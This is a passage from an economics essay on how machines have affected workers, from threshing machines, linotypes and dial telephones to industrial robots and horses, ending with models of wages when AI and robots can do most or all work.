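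Historians have also blamed the riots on bad harvests, stingy poor relief and enclosure, which had turned common land into private fields. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested the part that machines played in *Rage Against the Machines* (2020). No list of threshing machines exists, so they searched local newspapers for advertisements for farms to buy or rent, which often mentioned the machines. Roughly a quarter of parishes with an advertised machine had a riot, compared with about one in seven of the others.

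Parishes with threshing machines might have rioted more because their farmers were harsher employers or because they were poorer. To separate the effect of the machines from these other causes, Caprettini and Voth used soil type. Early threshing machines worked best on wheat, which grows well on heavy soil, so the share of heavy soil in a parish helps to predict whether farmers there bought one. Parishes with more heavy soil, which were therefore more likely to have machines, also rioted more. The method assumes that heavy soil affected unrest only through the machines. That is doubtful, since wheat farms needed many men at harvest and few in winter even without a machine. Still, the rioters targeted threshing machines, which is consistent with the statistical result.

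Riots were less common where labourers could find other jobs nearby, and the link between machines and riots was stronger where enclosure had made labourers poorer. The government hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the century, because many farmers were slow to bring their machines back, which gave the labourers some more winters of work.

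### Printers and the linotype

American printers kept the jobs of operating the linotype, which the *New York Tribune* first used in 1886. Before then, a compositor set a newspaper by picking metal letters from a case one at a time, arranging them in lines, and putting every letter back afterwards. The linotype did away with most of this work. An operator typed at a keyboard, and the machine cast each line as a single piece of metal that the printer could later melt down. One operator could do the work of several hand compositors.

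George Barnett, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, studied the introduction of the linotype in a 1904 article and again in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926). The International Typographical Union accepted the linotype but insisted that trained printers run it at union rates, and most newspapers agreed. The newspapers gave up little, because a good operator had to spell, punctuate, divide words and read bad handwriting, and compositors already knew how to do this. The union also won shorter hours, which spread the work among more people.

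Demand also helped, because cheaper typesetting let publishers print longer newspapers and more of everything else. Barnett found that the trade soon needed as many printers as before. This was good for union members who could learn the keyboard, but it didn't help compositors who were too old or slow to learn it, or the typists whom publishers might have trained at lower pay.

Barnett also looked at glass-bottle blowers, who had a strong union too. The automatic bottle machine that spread after 1905 gathered the molten glass and shaped the bottle without a blower. The union accepted lower wages to compete with it, but the blowers still lost their trade. So the printers' success depended both on their union and on the fact that running the linotype required their knowledge.

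### Telephone operators before and after the dial

AT&T took decades to replace its operators because so much of its business depended on them, but in any one town the change was sudden. Engineers prepared for two or three years, then cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment in a few minutes. Callers began to dial for themselves, and most of the local operators had no work left.

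Towns switched to dial telephones at different times, which gave researchers an unusually good way to measure the effects. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 towns and small cities that switched before the 1940 census with more than 2,500 that did not.

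Following the operators themselves was harder because most women changed their surnames when they married, so ordinary matching between censuses loses them. To find them, Feigenbaum and Gross used a genealogy website where people link census records to their own ancestors. They traced 27,473 operators over ten years and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

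After adjusting for how other women fared, operators in towns that switched to automatic exchanges were 8 percentage points less likely than operators elsewhere to be telephone operators ten years later. The gap was about a third of the share of operators elsewhere who stayed in the job. The effect was worst for those who had been over 25, who were about 7 points less likely to be working and more likely to have moved away. Operators who had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have held.

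These averages would have been larger if operators had not left so often anyway. Turnover was as high as 40% a year. At that rate, if every operator had been equally likely to leave, only about a fifth of those at the switchboard when preparations began would have remained three years later. But most of those who left were young women who would soon have married or changed jobs, while the older women who stayed had hoped to make a career of it.

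The next cohort of young women fared better. The number of young operators in a town fell by 50% to 80% after the switch, which removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. (AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940.) But the share of these young women who worked did not fall. More of them became secretaries and typists, at similar pay, or waitresses, at lower pay, and these jobs replaced most of the lost ones. Those aged 16 to 20 moved mainly into restaurant work, so even this cohort ended up slightly worse off.

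The estimated change in employment is almost zero, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a loss as large as the number of operators' jobs that disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no fall in wages, but they couldn't rule out one of 10%. The growth in other occupations is better evidence that the towns adjusted.

It is less clear why those other jobs grew, but Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become available, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, for example when a doctor started using a stenographer to take notes. Young women did not push other groups out of secretarial work. Cheaper calls can't explain the growth either, because telephone companies usually raised their rates when they brought in dialling. However, young women's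 employment did fall in towns that relied heavily on manufacturing or that the Great Depression hit hardest.

### What decided the outcome

The table sets the five groups side by side.

| Workers | Did the machine still need their skill? | Other work nearby | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinners | Hardly | Little outside the mill districts | None |
| Hand-loom weavers | Hardly | Few factory jobs until the 1820s | Unions illegal until 1824 |
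| Threshers | No | Varied by parish | Riots |
| Compositors | Yes | Growing printing trade | Strong union |
| Telephone operators | Only for long-distance and enquiry calls | Growing office and restaurant work | Weak by the 1920s |

The availability of other work nearby seems to have mattered most. Young women in telephone towns did well where offices were hiring and badly where they weren't, and threshers rioted less where they could find other work. These two cases are the strongest evidence because both compare places that had the machine with places that didn't. The other three are single histories in which many things changed at once, so nobody can say how the weavers would have fared with a union, or the printers without one.

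Being young helped only when there was other work to take up. A 15-year-old girl in Lowell in 1939 could train as a typist, but a girl the same age in a Suffolk village in 1800 had lost the work her mother had planned to teach her. Where other work existed, age mattered a great deal, because older workers had spent more years in the old job and found it harder to move.

Skill protected workers when the new machine could use it. Bottle blowers were as skilled as compositors, but their skill didn't protect them. A trade that is hard to learn can keep newcomers out and wages high, but high wages can also make a machine more worth inventing, as they did in weaving.

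Unions were most successful at bargaining when employers still needed their members' work. When employers needed only a union's agreement to new machines, the most it could do was trade that agreement for concessions. In 1974 the New York printers' union let newspapers bring in computerised typesetting, which did not need compositors, in return for lifetime jobs for its existing members. Like the West Coast dockers, the printers got a good deal for people already in the trade, and hardly anyone entered it after them.

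## What studies of industrial robots have found about jobs and wages

The histories of weavers, printers and telephone operators each follow one trade through one change, but industrial robots entered many industries in many countries from the early 1990s. Their suppliers reported how many they sold, so economists could compare places, firms and people more exposed to robots with those less exposed. The results seem at first to conflict. Firms that buy robots usually take on more workers, but American towns whose industries adopted robots lost jobs. German towns lost factory jobs but gained as many in services.

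### Counting robots

Most of this research relies on figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. IFR's *Industrial Robots* uses the International Organization for Standardization's definition of an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator that moves in three or more axes and does industrial work. For IFR, "reprogrammable" means the owner can change the machine's motions without physically altering it. The jointed arm that welds car bodies is a typical example. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, point out that looms, elevators, cranes and conveyor belts don't qualify, because each has a single purpose or needs an operator.

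The world's factories had a record 5 million robots in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%, and the United States was second with about 38,500. South Korea has the most robots relative to its workforce, with 1,066 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 469 in Germany and a world average of 152, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029, though as a trade association it has an incentive to be optimistic.

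The best-known studies cover years when robots were much rarer than they are now. The United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers of all kinds in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. Most comparisons leave out Japan, which had many more. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues explain in *Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that Japan's figures are hard to compare with other countries' because of a major reclassification of what counts as a robot there.

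### Seventeen countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, were the first to measure what industrial robots contributed to the economy. They compared industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007 to see whether those that added more robots did better or worse.

An industry with growing sales buys more of everything, including robots, so a simple comparison of industries would make robots seem to cause growth that had actually led to their purchase. To avoid this, economists look for an *instrument*, something that affects how many robots an industry buys but has no other influence on its output or jobs. Graetz and Michaels relied on robots being good at only a few tasks, such as welding and painting. Industries that had employed many people at those tasks had more reason to buy robots, whether or not their sales were growing.

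Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour of work, or about 5% over the 14 years. Prices also fell. In *Robots at work*, a summary of an earlier version of the research for the labour-economics institute IZA, they put the robots' contribution at one-sixth of all productivity growth.

The published estimates in *Robots at Work* show no statistically significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell. There may have been a modest fall in total employment that the data were too noisy to detect. Comparing industries also can't show what happened to the people who left. If a car plant cuts 50 welders, the car industry's figures look the same whether all of them found work in hospitals or none found work at all.

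### American towns

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared places instead of industries. They divided the mainland United States into 722 *commuting zones*, areas within which people travel to work, and looked at how jobs and wages changed in each between 1990 and 2007. A welder who takes a hospital job in the same zone still counts as employed, so this method captures much of what an industry comparison misses.

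They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they inferred its exposure from the industries it had:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Suppose that car makers added 10 robots per thousand workers, food processors added 2 and nobody else added any. A town with 20% of its jobs in car plants and 10% in food processing has an exposure of 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 2, or 2.2. A town with the same food processing but no car plant has an exposure of 0.2. (The full measure also allows for growth in each industry's output.)

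Here too, the robots might be a result of what was happening to jobs rather than the cause. A strong union could push up wages in car plants, which would encourage car makers to buy robots and to cut jobs for other reasons. A recession in Detroit would affect both hiring and robot purchases. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used as their instrument the robots that the same industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A recession in Detroit does not lead Swedish factories to buy robots, so if Swedish and American car makers both bought many, the likely reason is that robots had become good at making cars. They left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its robot use might be a poor guide to America's. They also used each zone's mix of industries in 1970, before robots could have changed it.

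One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's people who had jobs by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone with no exposure to robots. That is 3.9 fewer people with jobs per thousand. If 60% of people work, one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people, so each robot reduced employment by about 6.5 people. Acemoglu and Restrepo put the figure at about six.

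The six jobs lost per robot include some outside the factory, so the figure doesn't mean that a robot does the work of six people. Laid-off factory workers spend less, and nearby shops, builders and hairdressers then need fewer staff.

The loss is smaller for the country as a whole, because people elsewhere buy the cheaper goods and some of them own shares in the firms that saved money. Zones without robots share in these benefits too, so comparing zones can't measure them. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead calculated them with a model of trade between zones. They found that each extra robot per thousand workers lowers national employment by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, a loss of 3.3 workers per robot. MIT Sloan, the business school, puts the total at about 400,000 jobs. The losses were hard on the towns concerned, but they amount to roughly 0.3% of American employment in 2007 and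 barely show in national statistics.

### How far to trust the instrument

The instrument fails if something else affected the same industries in both America and Europe. Chinese competition is the obvious candidate, since it could have eliminated jobs in American factories while pushing European ones to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the industries adopting robots were mostly not the ones facing the most imports from China and Mexico, or those moving work abroad or buying the most computers. Zones that were later highly exposed to robots had also done no worse than others between 1970 and 1990, whereas they probably would have done worse if their industries had already been in decline.

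European robots could also have harmed American workers directly. If robots made French and Italian goods cheaper, American plants would have lost sales and cut jobs. The estimated effect of American robots would then include some of those losses. To control for trade, Acemoglu and Restrepo collected figures on Chinese and Mexican imports and on exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea, but no such control can be perfect.

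The data are also less varied than you might expect from 722 zones, because every zone's exposure comes from the same 19 industries, and car makers owned 38% of the robots. The study therefore largely compares places that make cars with places that don't, and car towns had other troubles in those years. But Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the results hold without relying on the car industry. The robot counts also have gaps. IFR could not assign about 30% of robots to any industry, so Acemoglu and Restrepo spread them across industries in proportion to the rest, and the American figures by industry begin only in 2004.

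None of these weaknesses seems serious enough to overturn the local result. The figure of 3.3 workers per robot is less certain, because it depends on a model of how zones trade as well as on the data. Acemoglu and Restrepo tested other machinery, computers and general productivity growth in the same way and found no negative effect on jobs or wages, so the harm seems to come from machines that take over tasks and not from investment itself.

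### German factories

Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, so if each robot had eliminated several jobs, the effect should have been visible in German unemployment. *Adjusting to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2018) studied German regions from 1994 to 2014, using a measure of exposure like the American one, and followed individual workers in administrative records. Regions that specialised in robot-using industries lost manufacturing jobs but gained enough jobs in business services to keep total employment unchanged.

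Robots did not make factory workers more likely to lose their jobs. Those already employed stayed with their employer, often in a different occupation. According to the published abstract in the University of Konstanz's *Arbeitsmärkte in Zeiten von Robotertechnik*, robots were linked to more stable employment for these workers, and their new jobs were better than the old ones. Young people entering the labour market bore most of the loss, because the factory jobs they might have taken no longer existed. Some therefore went to college or university instead of starting an apprenticeship.

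Among the telephone operators, by contrast, the older women lost most. Their exchanges changed over all at once, while German factories could shrink by not replacing people who retired. That spared the people with most to lose, but it also makes the harm harder to see, because people a factory never hired don't appear in its records as lost workers.

German regions recovered their jobs when American ones did not, possibly in part because Germany makes robots as well as using them. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated that Germany's exports of robot-related equipment per worker were more than six times those of the United States, so some of the new work that robots created was in Germany. German car makers also sell a large part of their output abroad, and cheaper production may have won them customers from foreign factories. If so, part of the German result depended on other countries losing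 jobs. Whatever the explanation, the effect of one more robot clearly varies from country to country.

### Firms that buy robots and firms that compete with them

Studies of individual firms have had much more encouraging results. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, review studies from Spain, France, Denmark, Canada and the United States, most of which found that firms became more productive and took on more workers after adopting robots. They found similar results in the Netherlands. Between 2009 and 2020, Dutch firms that adopted robots raised output by 14.9% and hours worked by 4.3%, compared with similar firms that did not. The labour share of those firms fell by 4.6 percentage points, so workers received a smaller share of a larger total.

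Firms that adopt robots can add workers even while their region loses jobs. Suppose ten firms make door handles, each with 100 workers. One buys robots, cuts its prices, wins customers and grows to 104 workers. The other nine lose sales and shrink to 99 each, so total employment falls from 1,000 to 995. The firm with robots now has about 5% more workers than each rival, but it grew by only 4%, and the rest of the gap comes from the rivals' losses. A study of regions counts both kinds of firm, because it measures exposure to robots by industry and includes everyone who works in each industry.

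Researchers found that firms in France and Spain shrank when their competitors adopted robots. In the Netherlands, Acemoglu and colleagues measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that went to robot users. When that share rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms), hours worked at competing firms fell by 6%.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of the net effect on hours worked. Adopters employed 6.8% of the workers in the sample, so a 4.3% rise in their hours added about 0.3% to the total. The average worker at a firm without robots was in an industry where competitors with robots had 3.2% of sales. That is about 0.3 of a standard deviation among those workers, so the average firm without robots would have lost about 1.8% of its hours. Across the sector, this is a loss of roughly 1.6% against a gain of 0.3%. The calculation mixes averages for workers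 with an estimate for firms, and it leaves out any jobs that lower prices created in other trades. Even if it is wrong by a factor of two, the losses at firms without robots outweigh the adopters' gains.

Acemoglu and colleagues also used Dutch tax records to see which workers inside the firms gained. They separated workers whose tasks a robot could do, such as those in routine blue-collar jobs, from everyone else. The table shows how each group's hourly wages changed after their employer adopted robots.

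| Workers at firms that adopted robots | All workers compared | Same person followed over time |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a robot could take | −5.4% | −1% |
| Other tasks | +3.4% | +1.5% |

The effects shrink in the last column because firms that adopted robots already employed people with higher earning power, especially in the jobs that robots don't do. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute about half of the effect to such differences between workers, though by these figures it is more than half. Workers in the first row were also less likely to stay in work and worked fewer hours. Only about a tenth of the workforce was in routine blue-collar jobs, so more people gained than lost.

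The study identifies adopters crudely. It counts a firm if it has imported more than about €2,500 worth of goods under the customs code for industrial robots. Robots cost roughly $44,000 to $88,000 each, by Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures, so some "adopters" may have bought little more than a part. A firm that bought its robot from a Dutch dealer would presumably count as having none. Other cut-offs gave much the same results, but there were only 218 adopters among nearly 47,000 firms. The records also cover too short a period to show what happens to wages many years after the robots arrive.

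Studies disagree about whether less educated workers lose. In Denmark, firms with robots grew while production workers did worse, and one French study found losses for people with little education. But another French study found job gains even for unskilled production workers, and a Finnish one found no harm to the low-skilled. These results conflict less than they seem to. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, the last two studies measured investment in equipment more broadly, which includes many machines that need someone to run them. Such machines are closer to mechanisation than to automation, and Acemoglu and Restrepo had found no harm from them in the United States either.

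### China and the warehouses

Newer studies show in more detail who gains and who loses from robots, and they have not overturned the older results. The larger change is that most new robots now go to China, while most of the evidence comes from Europe and North America.

In 2025 Chinese electronics factories installed 96,400 robots, car plants 78,900 and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Car makers' installations rose by 38% in a year. If each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs, as in the American national estimate, all the robots China installed that year would eliminate about 1.2 million. The true figure would be lower even then, because some new robots replaced worn-out ones.

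There are good reasons not to apply the American figure to China at all. IFR expects labour shortages in an ageing population to drive much of the Chinese demand for robots. The robot industry has an interest in claiming this, but it fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier finding that countries adopt robots faster when they are short of middle-aged workers. A robot displaces nobody if it takes over from a retiring welder whom the factory can't replace. Chinese factories also sell to the whole world, so China may resemble the door-handle firm that bought the robots. Some of the job losses could then fall on car workers in countries that installed few robots, and a comparison of Chinese regions would miss them.

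This research mostly leaves out warehouse robots. The IFR counts machines that carry goods around a building as service robots rather than industrial robots, and manufacturers sold 117,000 transport and logistics robots in 2025. Amazon has the largest fleet whose size is public, and its annual reports and announcements make it possible to compare the number of robots with the number of staff.

| Date | Robots | Employees | Employees per robot |
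|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 200,000 | 798,000 | 4 |
| 2022 | about 520,000 | 1.54 million | 3 |
| Mid-2025 | about 1 million | 1.55 million | 1.5 |

Before 2022 Amazon was adding both robots and employees, as firms that adopted robots in the European studies usually did. Since then its number of robots has nearly doubled and its number of employees has barely changed, though sales kept growing. Amazon had hired so fast during the pandemic boom in online shopping that it had too many workers when the boom ended, so these figures don't show that robots began replacing people in 2022. The employee count also includes office and supermarket staff and leaves out the many delivery drivers who work for contractors.

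These figures cover only Amazon and include no comparison, so they can't show how many people it would employ without robots, or how many jobs disappeared at shops that lost customers to it. People on both sides of the argument quote company totals like these more than any other evidence, although they are the least informative kind in this field.

### From welding arms to general-purpose robots

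All of the estimates describe the effect of adding a few robots in one place over one period, when most of the economy had none. Scaling them up gives absurd results. If one robot per thousand workers lowers American employment by 0.2 percentage points, a hundred per thousand would lower it by 20. Wages, prices and investment would change long before then, in ways that data from 1990 to 2007 could not show.

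Robots that can do many kinds of work are too new to appear in any of these studies. Firms and laboratories installed about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mainly for research and data collection, according to Counterpoint Research figures in OODA Loop's *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*. That is less than 3% of the number of industrial robots installed that year. Counterpoint expects the total to pass 100,000 by 2027.

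A capable general-purpose robot could spread faster than a welding arm. About two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes to specialists, most of them local, who install, program and maintain it. This limits which firms can afford one, but it also creates work. A robot that could learn a new task in an afternoon would need far less of this help, so it would suit many more employers and support fewer technicians. Robotera's six months of adjustments at one logistics centre suggest that robots cannot yet learn that quickly.

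Cheap general-purpose robots might also save much more money on each task than welding arms did. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, larger savings are better for wages, so each task lost could do less harm than it did in the American towns.

But the German result depended on service jobs being available, and industrial robots could not do those jobs. The machines that took over welders' work were bolted to factory floors and could not be used in hospitals, restaurants or offices. A robot that could carry trays, clean rooms and stock shelves would take over tasks in factories and services at the same time.

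## Horses, comparative advantage and the case where machines do everything better

Horses are the one kind of worker that general-purpose machines have replaced almost completely. But the number of horses grew for most of a century while engines were taking work from them, and only then fell.

### Why railways meant more horses

In early 1830, before the railway opened, 29 horse-drawn coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester. By 1833 only one did. In 1831 a coach owner predicted the "annihilation" of his trade, and on routes like this one he was right, according to the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. But horses still carried passengers and goods to and from the stations, and by the essay's figures, the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

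Horse numbers also rose in the United States while its railways grew from about 3,000 miles of line in 1840 to more than 190,000 in 1900. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) puts the American horse population at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. *Changes in the Horse Industry* (Kentucky Equine Research) gives 8.3 million horses, ponies and mules for 1870 and 21.5 million for 1900. The human population grew about as fast, so the country had roughly one horse for every four people in both 1840 and 1920.

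Horses had stayed in use after the arrival of canals, on which one horse could pull about 50 times as much as it could with a cart, and then after the arrival of steam. Anyone judging by this record in 1900 would have thought horses were safe from replacement.

### The engine that could do the rest

Locomotives need rails, so horses kept most of the work away from the railway. Petrol engines then took over that work, starting in the cities. The number of horses off farms in the United States fell by 89% between 1910 and 1925, from 3.45 million to 380,000, according to estimates cited in *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001).

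Tractors took about forty years to replace horses on farms. High costs and low wages slowed the change, as the model of tractor adoption suggests, and so did the limits of early tractors, which could pull ploughs and harrows but could not weed between rows of growing crops. In 1915 International Harvester told farmers in a sales booklet that "some horses will always have to be kept" for the light jobs. But the company's Farmall tractor of 1924 could drive between growing rows. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling, and within six years 95% of new tractors had them.

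The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The table's animal counts for 1920 to 1950 come from Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a US Department of Agriculture report. The 1960 count and the estimates of pulling power come from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | 11% |
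| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | under 3 million | 97% |

Many farms kept horses after machines had taken over most of the work. In 1940 more than 70% of farms still had horses or mules, and fewer than 5% had a tractor but no horses or mules. By 1956 about a third of farms still used them, but two-thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days a year.

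A horse has to be fed every day, even if it works only ten days a year. A farm horse needed the crop from about three acres, and at the peak in 1915 American horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, which made a horse cheaper to keep. But farmers also had to spend time looking after their horses. The Department of Agriculture estimated that this took 792 million hours in 1944, or about 63 hours per animal, and those hours became more expensive as wages rose.

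At first, farmers did not kill most of the animals they stopped needing. In 1940 the number on farms fell by 314,000, while federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 19,000. By 1956 slaughter, mostly for dog and cat food, equalled nearly half of that year's decline.

### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, used the horse to attack a common way of measuring how well workers are doing. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) pointed out that dividing the harvest by the number of horses shows the "productivity" of horses rising steadily while tractors were replacing them. He said the same of telephone operators. Calls per operator would be highest when only one operator remained, and would become infinite when the company dismissed her.

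Leontief doubted that new investment could employ everyone whom machines displaced. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million and needed fewer than fifty men a shift. Yet Leontief did not expect people to share the horse's fate. "Human beings are not horses; they can reason," he wrote, and in a democracy they can vote. He wanted them to vote for a shorter working week with support for their incomes. The working week in manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then stopped falling.

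American unemployment passed 10% in 1982 and has mostly been far lower since, so the lasting rise he feared did not come. That counts against his forecast more than against the comparison, because tractors and trucks could do nearly everything a horse did, while no machine of the 1980s could do nearly everything a person does.

Other economists have added that people can take up new tasks, own machines, and buy what the economy produces, none of which a horse can do. Many also rely on comparative advantage. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that it "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform".

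### The wage ceiling

Suppose a machine can do 10 lifts or 2 inspections in an hour, and a person can do 1 of either. The machine has an absolute advantage in both tasks. But for each inspection, the machine gives up 5 lifts, while a person gives up only 1. People therefore have a comparative advantage in inspecting.

Suppose each beam in a building needs one lift and one inspection, and the builder has 10 machine-hours and 100 person-hours. A machine lifts a beam in 0.1 hours and inspects it in 0.5, while a person needs an hour for each task. Machines working alone finish about 17 beams, and people working alone finish 50. If the machines do all the lifting and the people do all the inspecting, they finish 100. The builder will therefore pay people to inspect, even though machines do it twice as fast.

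This works because machines are scarce. Now suppose the builder can rent as many as he likes at *r* dollars an hour. An inspection by machine costs half of *r*, so he will not pay a person more than that for an hour in which the person does one:

highest wage = *r* ÷ 2

If the machine rents for $30 an hour, a person can earn at most $15 an hour inspecting, and if it rents for $4, at most $2. Lifting would pay at most a tenth of the rent. People still have a comparative advantage in inspecting at either rent, and anyone willing to work for $2 an hour can find a job. Comparative advantage determines which task a person should do, but whether that task pays enough to live on depends on the machine's rent.

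The same calculation applies to real robots. If a Digit robot costs $13 an hour and works at half a person's speed, the wage ceiling for that work is about $26 an hour, not counting pay for anyone who looks after the robot.

Cheaper machines also make goods cheaper, which offsets some of the harm to workers. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest commentary, gives the example of a shoemaker who competes with machines. His shoes sell for less, but so does nearly everything he buys. The table applies this to the builder's inspector, who also pays $30 a night for a room.

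| Machine's rent | Highest wage | Cost of a beam made by machine | Hours of work to buy a beam | Hours of work to pay for the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $15 | $18 | 1.2 | 2 |
| $4 | $2 | $2.40 | 1.2 | 15 |

An inspector who bought only beams would notice no difference. But the price of a room need not fall, because a room stands on land, and machines that make everything else cheaply do not make more land. The shoemaker does well only if machines can make most of what he needs cheaply, as they can shoes.

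The essay on horse employment gives an example in which a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse's comparative advantage is in ploughing. If it ploughs an acre, the tractor is free for a fifth of the day and can haul another 10 ton-miles. The horse's day of work is therefore worth at most what those 10 ton-miles earn. As trucks and tractors made hauling cheap, that sum fell below the cost of feed, stabling and care, and the farmer did better without the horse, even though it still had a comparative advantage in ploughing.

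### When wages have to rise

Some economists have tried to prove that better machines must help workers. In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2017) compared economies that differ only in technology, after each has had time to adjust. They assumed that firms compete, that doubling every input doubles output, and that the interest rate stays the same.

Better technology lets such an economy produce more. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, owners of machines lose the gain once investment catches up, and it goes to labour, the input nobody can build more of. Average wages must rise as long as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and in most data they have become cheaper. Some workers can still lose, but if workers can move freely between occupations, everyone gains. The working paper version of *Robot Arithmetic* calls it impossible for every type of worker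 to lose, while the published version (Caselli and Manning, 2019) calls it "unlikely".

This is a useful correction to the idea that automation must make workers poorer, but it depends on labour being the scarce input, as Caselli and Manning acknowledge. If robots needed some rare material, its owners could take the gain. If robots became as good as people at everything, labour would no longer be scarce, and in their model both wages and prices would fall to zero. They call this case total abundance and say their method does not suit it. Horses were never the scarce input, because farmers could breed more of them.

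Restrepo, who built the task model with Acemoglu and now also advises the AI company Anthropic, has worked on the case that Caselli and Manning left open. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines it controls, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. In his model, people's pay settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. In the simplest case:

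output = *A* × (computing power + computing power that would replace all the workers)

*A* is the output from one unit of computing power. Suppose it is 1, and replacing each of 100 workers would take 2 units. With 1,000 units of computing power, output is 1,200 and workers receive 200 of it, or about 17%. If computing power grows tenfold, output rises more than eightfold, to 10,200. Workers still receive 200, so nobody's pay has fallen, but their share is now about 2%.

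Restrepo also uses his model to argue that if AI grew without limit, it would end up working on every task that growth depends on, rather than specialising and leaving some of them entirely to people. In the builder's case, specialising works with 10 machine-hours. With 20, the machines could lift far more beams than 100 people could inspect, so the builder would use some machine-hours for inspecting too. Less essential work, such as hospitality or live performance, might stay with people, but the ceiling would still limit their pay.

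His most surprising result is that total wages would be no lower than before such AI existed. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. If that were more than they could earn outside, competition would already have moved them there, so their wages outside must be at least as high.

The proof assumes that workers in the zone can get by without scarce resources that the AI economy could also use, and Restrepo says it fails otherwise. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. I think horses give good reason for doubt. A zone without tractors would have needed three acres of crops for each horse, and farmers had more profitable uses for that land. Amish farmers still work with horses, but they have land to do it on.

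The result also concerns the total, so individual workers can still lose a great deal. If a shortage of computing power holds automation back, Restrepo expects pay to adjust gradually. If computing power is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each breakthrough automates a task at once, and people who have just lost their last protected task see their pay drop suddenly to the ceiling.

### What could keep the ceiling high

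One argument is that computing power will stay scarce. A May 2026 article on the economics site Econlib compares AI to a master weaver who is better than his apprentice at everything but still has the apprentice wind the bobbins. It notes that transistor gates could shrink only about 140-fold before they were as narrow as a carbon atom, whereas the cost of running AI of a given level fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. But a further 140-fold fall in cost would still bring a $15 ceiling down to 11 cents, and firms can also build more chips and write better software. The article's stronger argument is that people will find new uses for cheap computing. Strong demand could keep its price up for a long time.

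By Restrepo's figures, computing power is scarce now. He puts the world's capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18, so all computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. But his capacity estimate uses a 2023 source, and a computer may need far less computation than a brain for the same task. According to an estimate in the AI Frontiers commentary, a phone can multiply 500 billion pairs of four-digit numbers in the minute a person takes to multiply one.

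Another argument is that customers will pay for work done by a person. If they do, a machine's work is not a substitute, and the ceiling does not apply. Albrecht cites experiments in which human-made artworks gained 44% in value when other people could not buy the same piece, while AI-made ones gained 21%. He also notes that as people get richer they spend more on services, which contain more labour than goods do. To show that labour would not vanish, he supposes that AI takes over 85% of the economy and that the other 15% of spending goes to things that are at least 30% human labour. Workers would then receive at least 4.5% of income.

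Albrecht calls this a lower bound, but its reliability depends on the two numbers he assumed. Workers now receive about 60% of American income, so output would have to grow about thirteenfold for their total pay to stay the same. He takes seriously the doubts of another economist, Philip Trammell, who expects a growing variety of machine-made goods to draw spending away from human ones. Trammell's example is Coca-Cola, whose share of the American soda market fell from half to below 20% as other drinks appeared.

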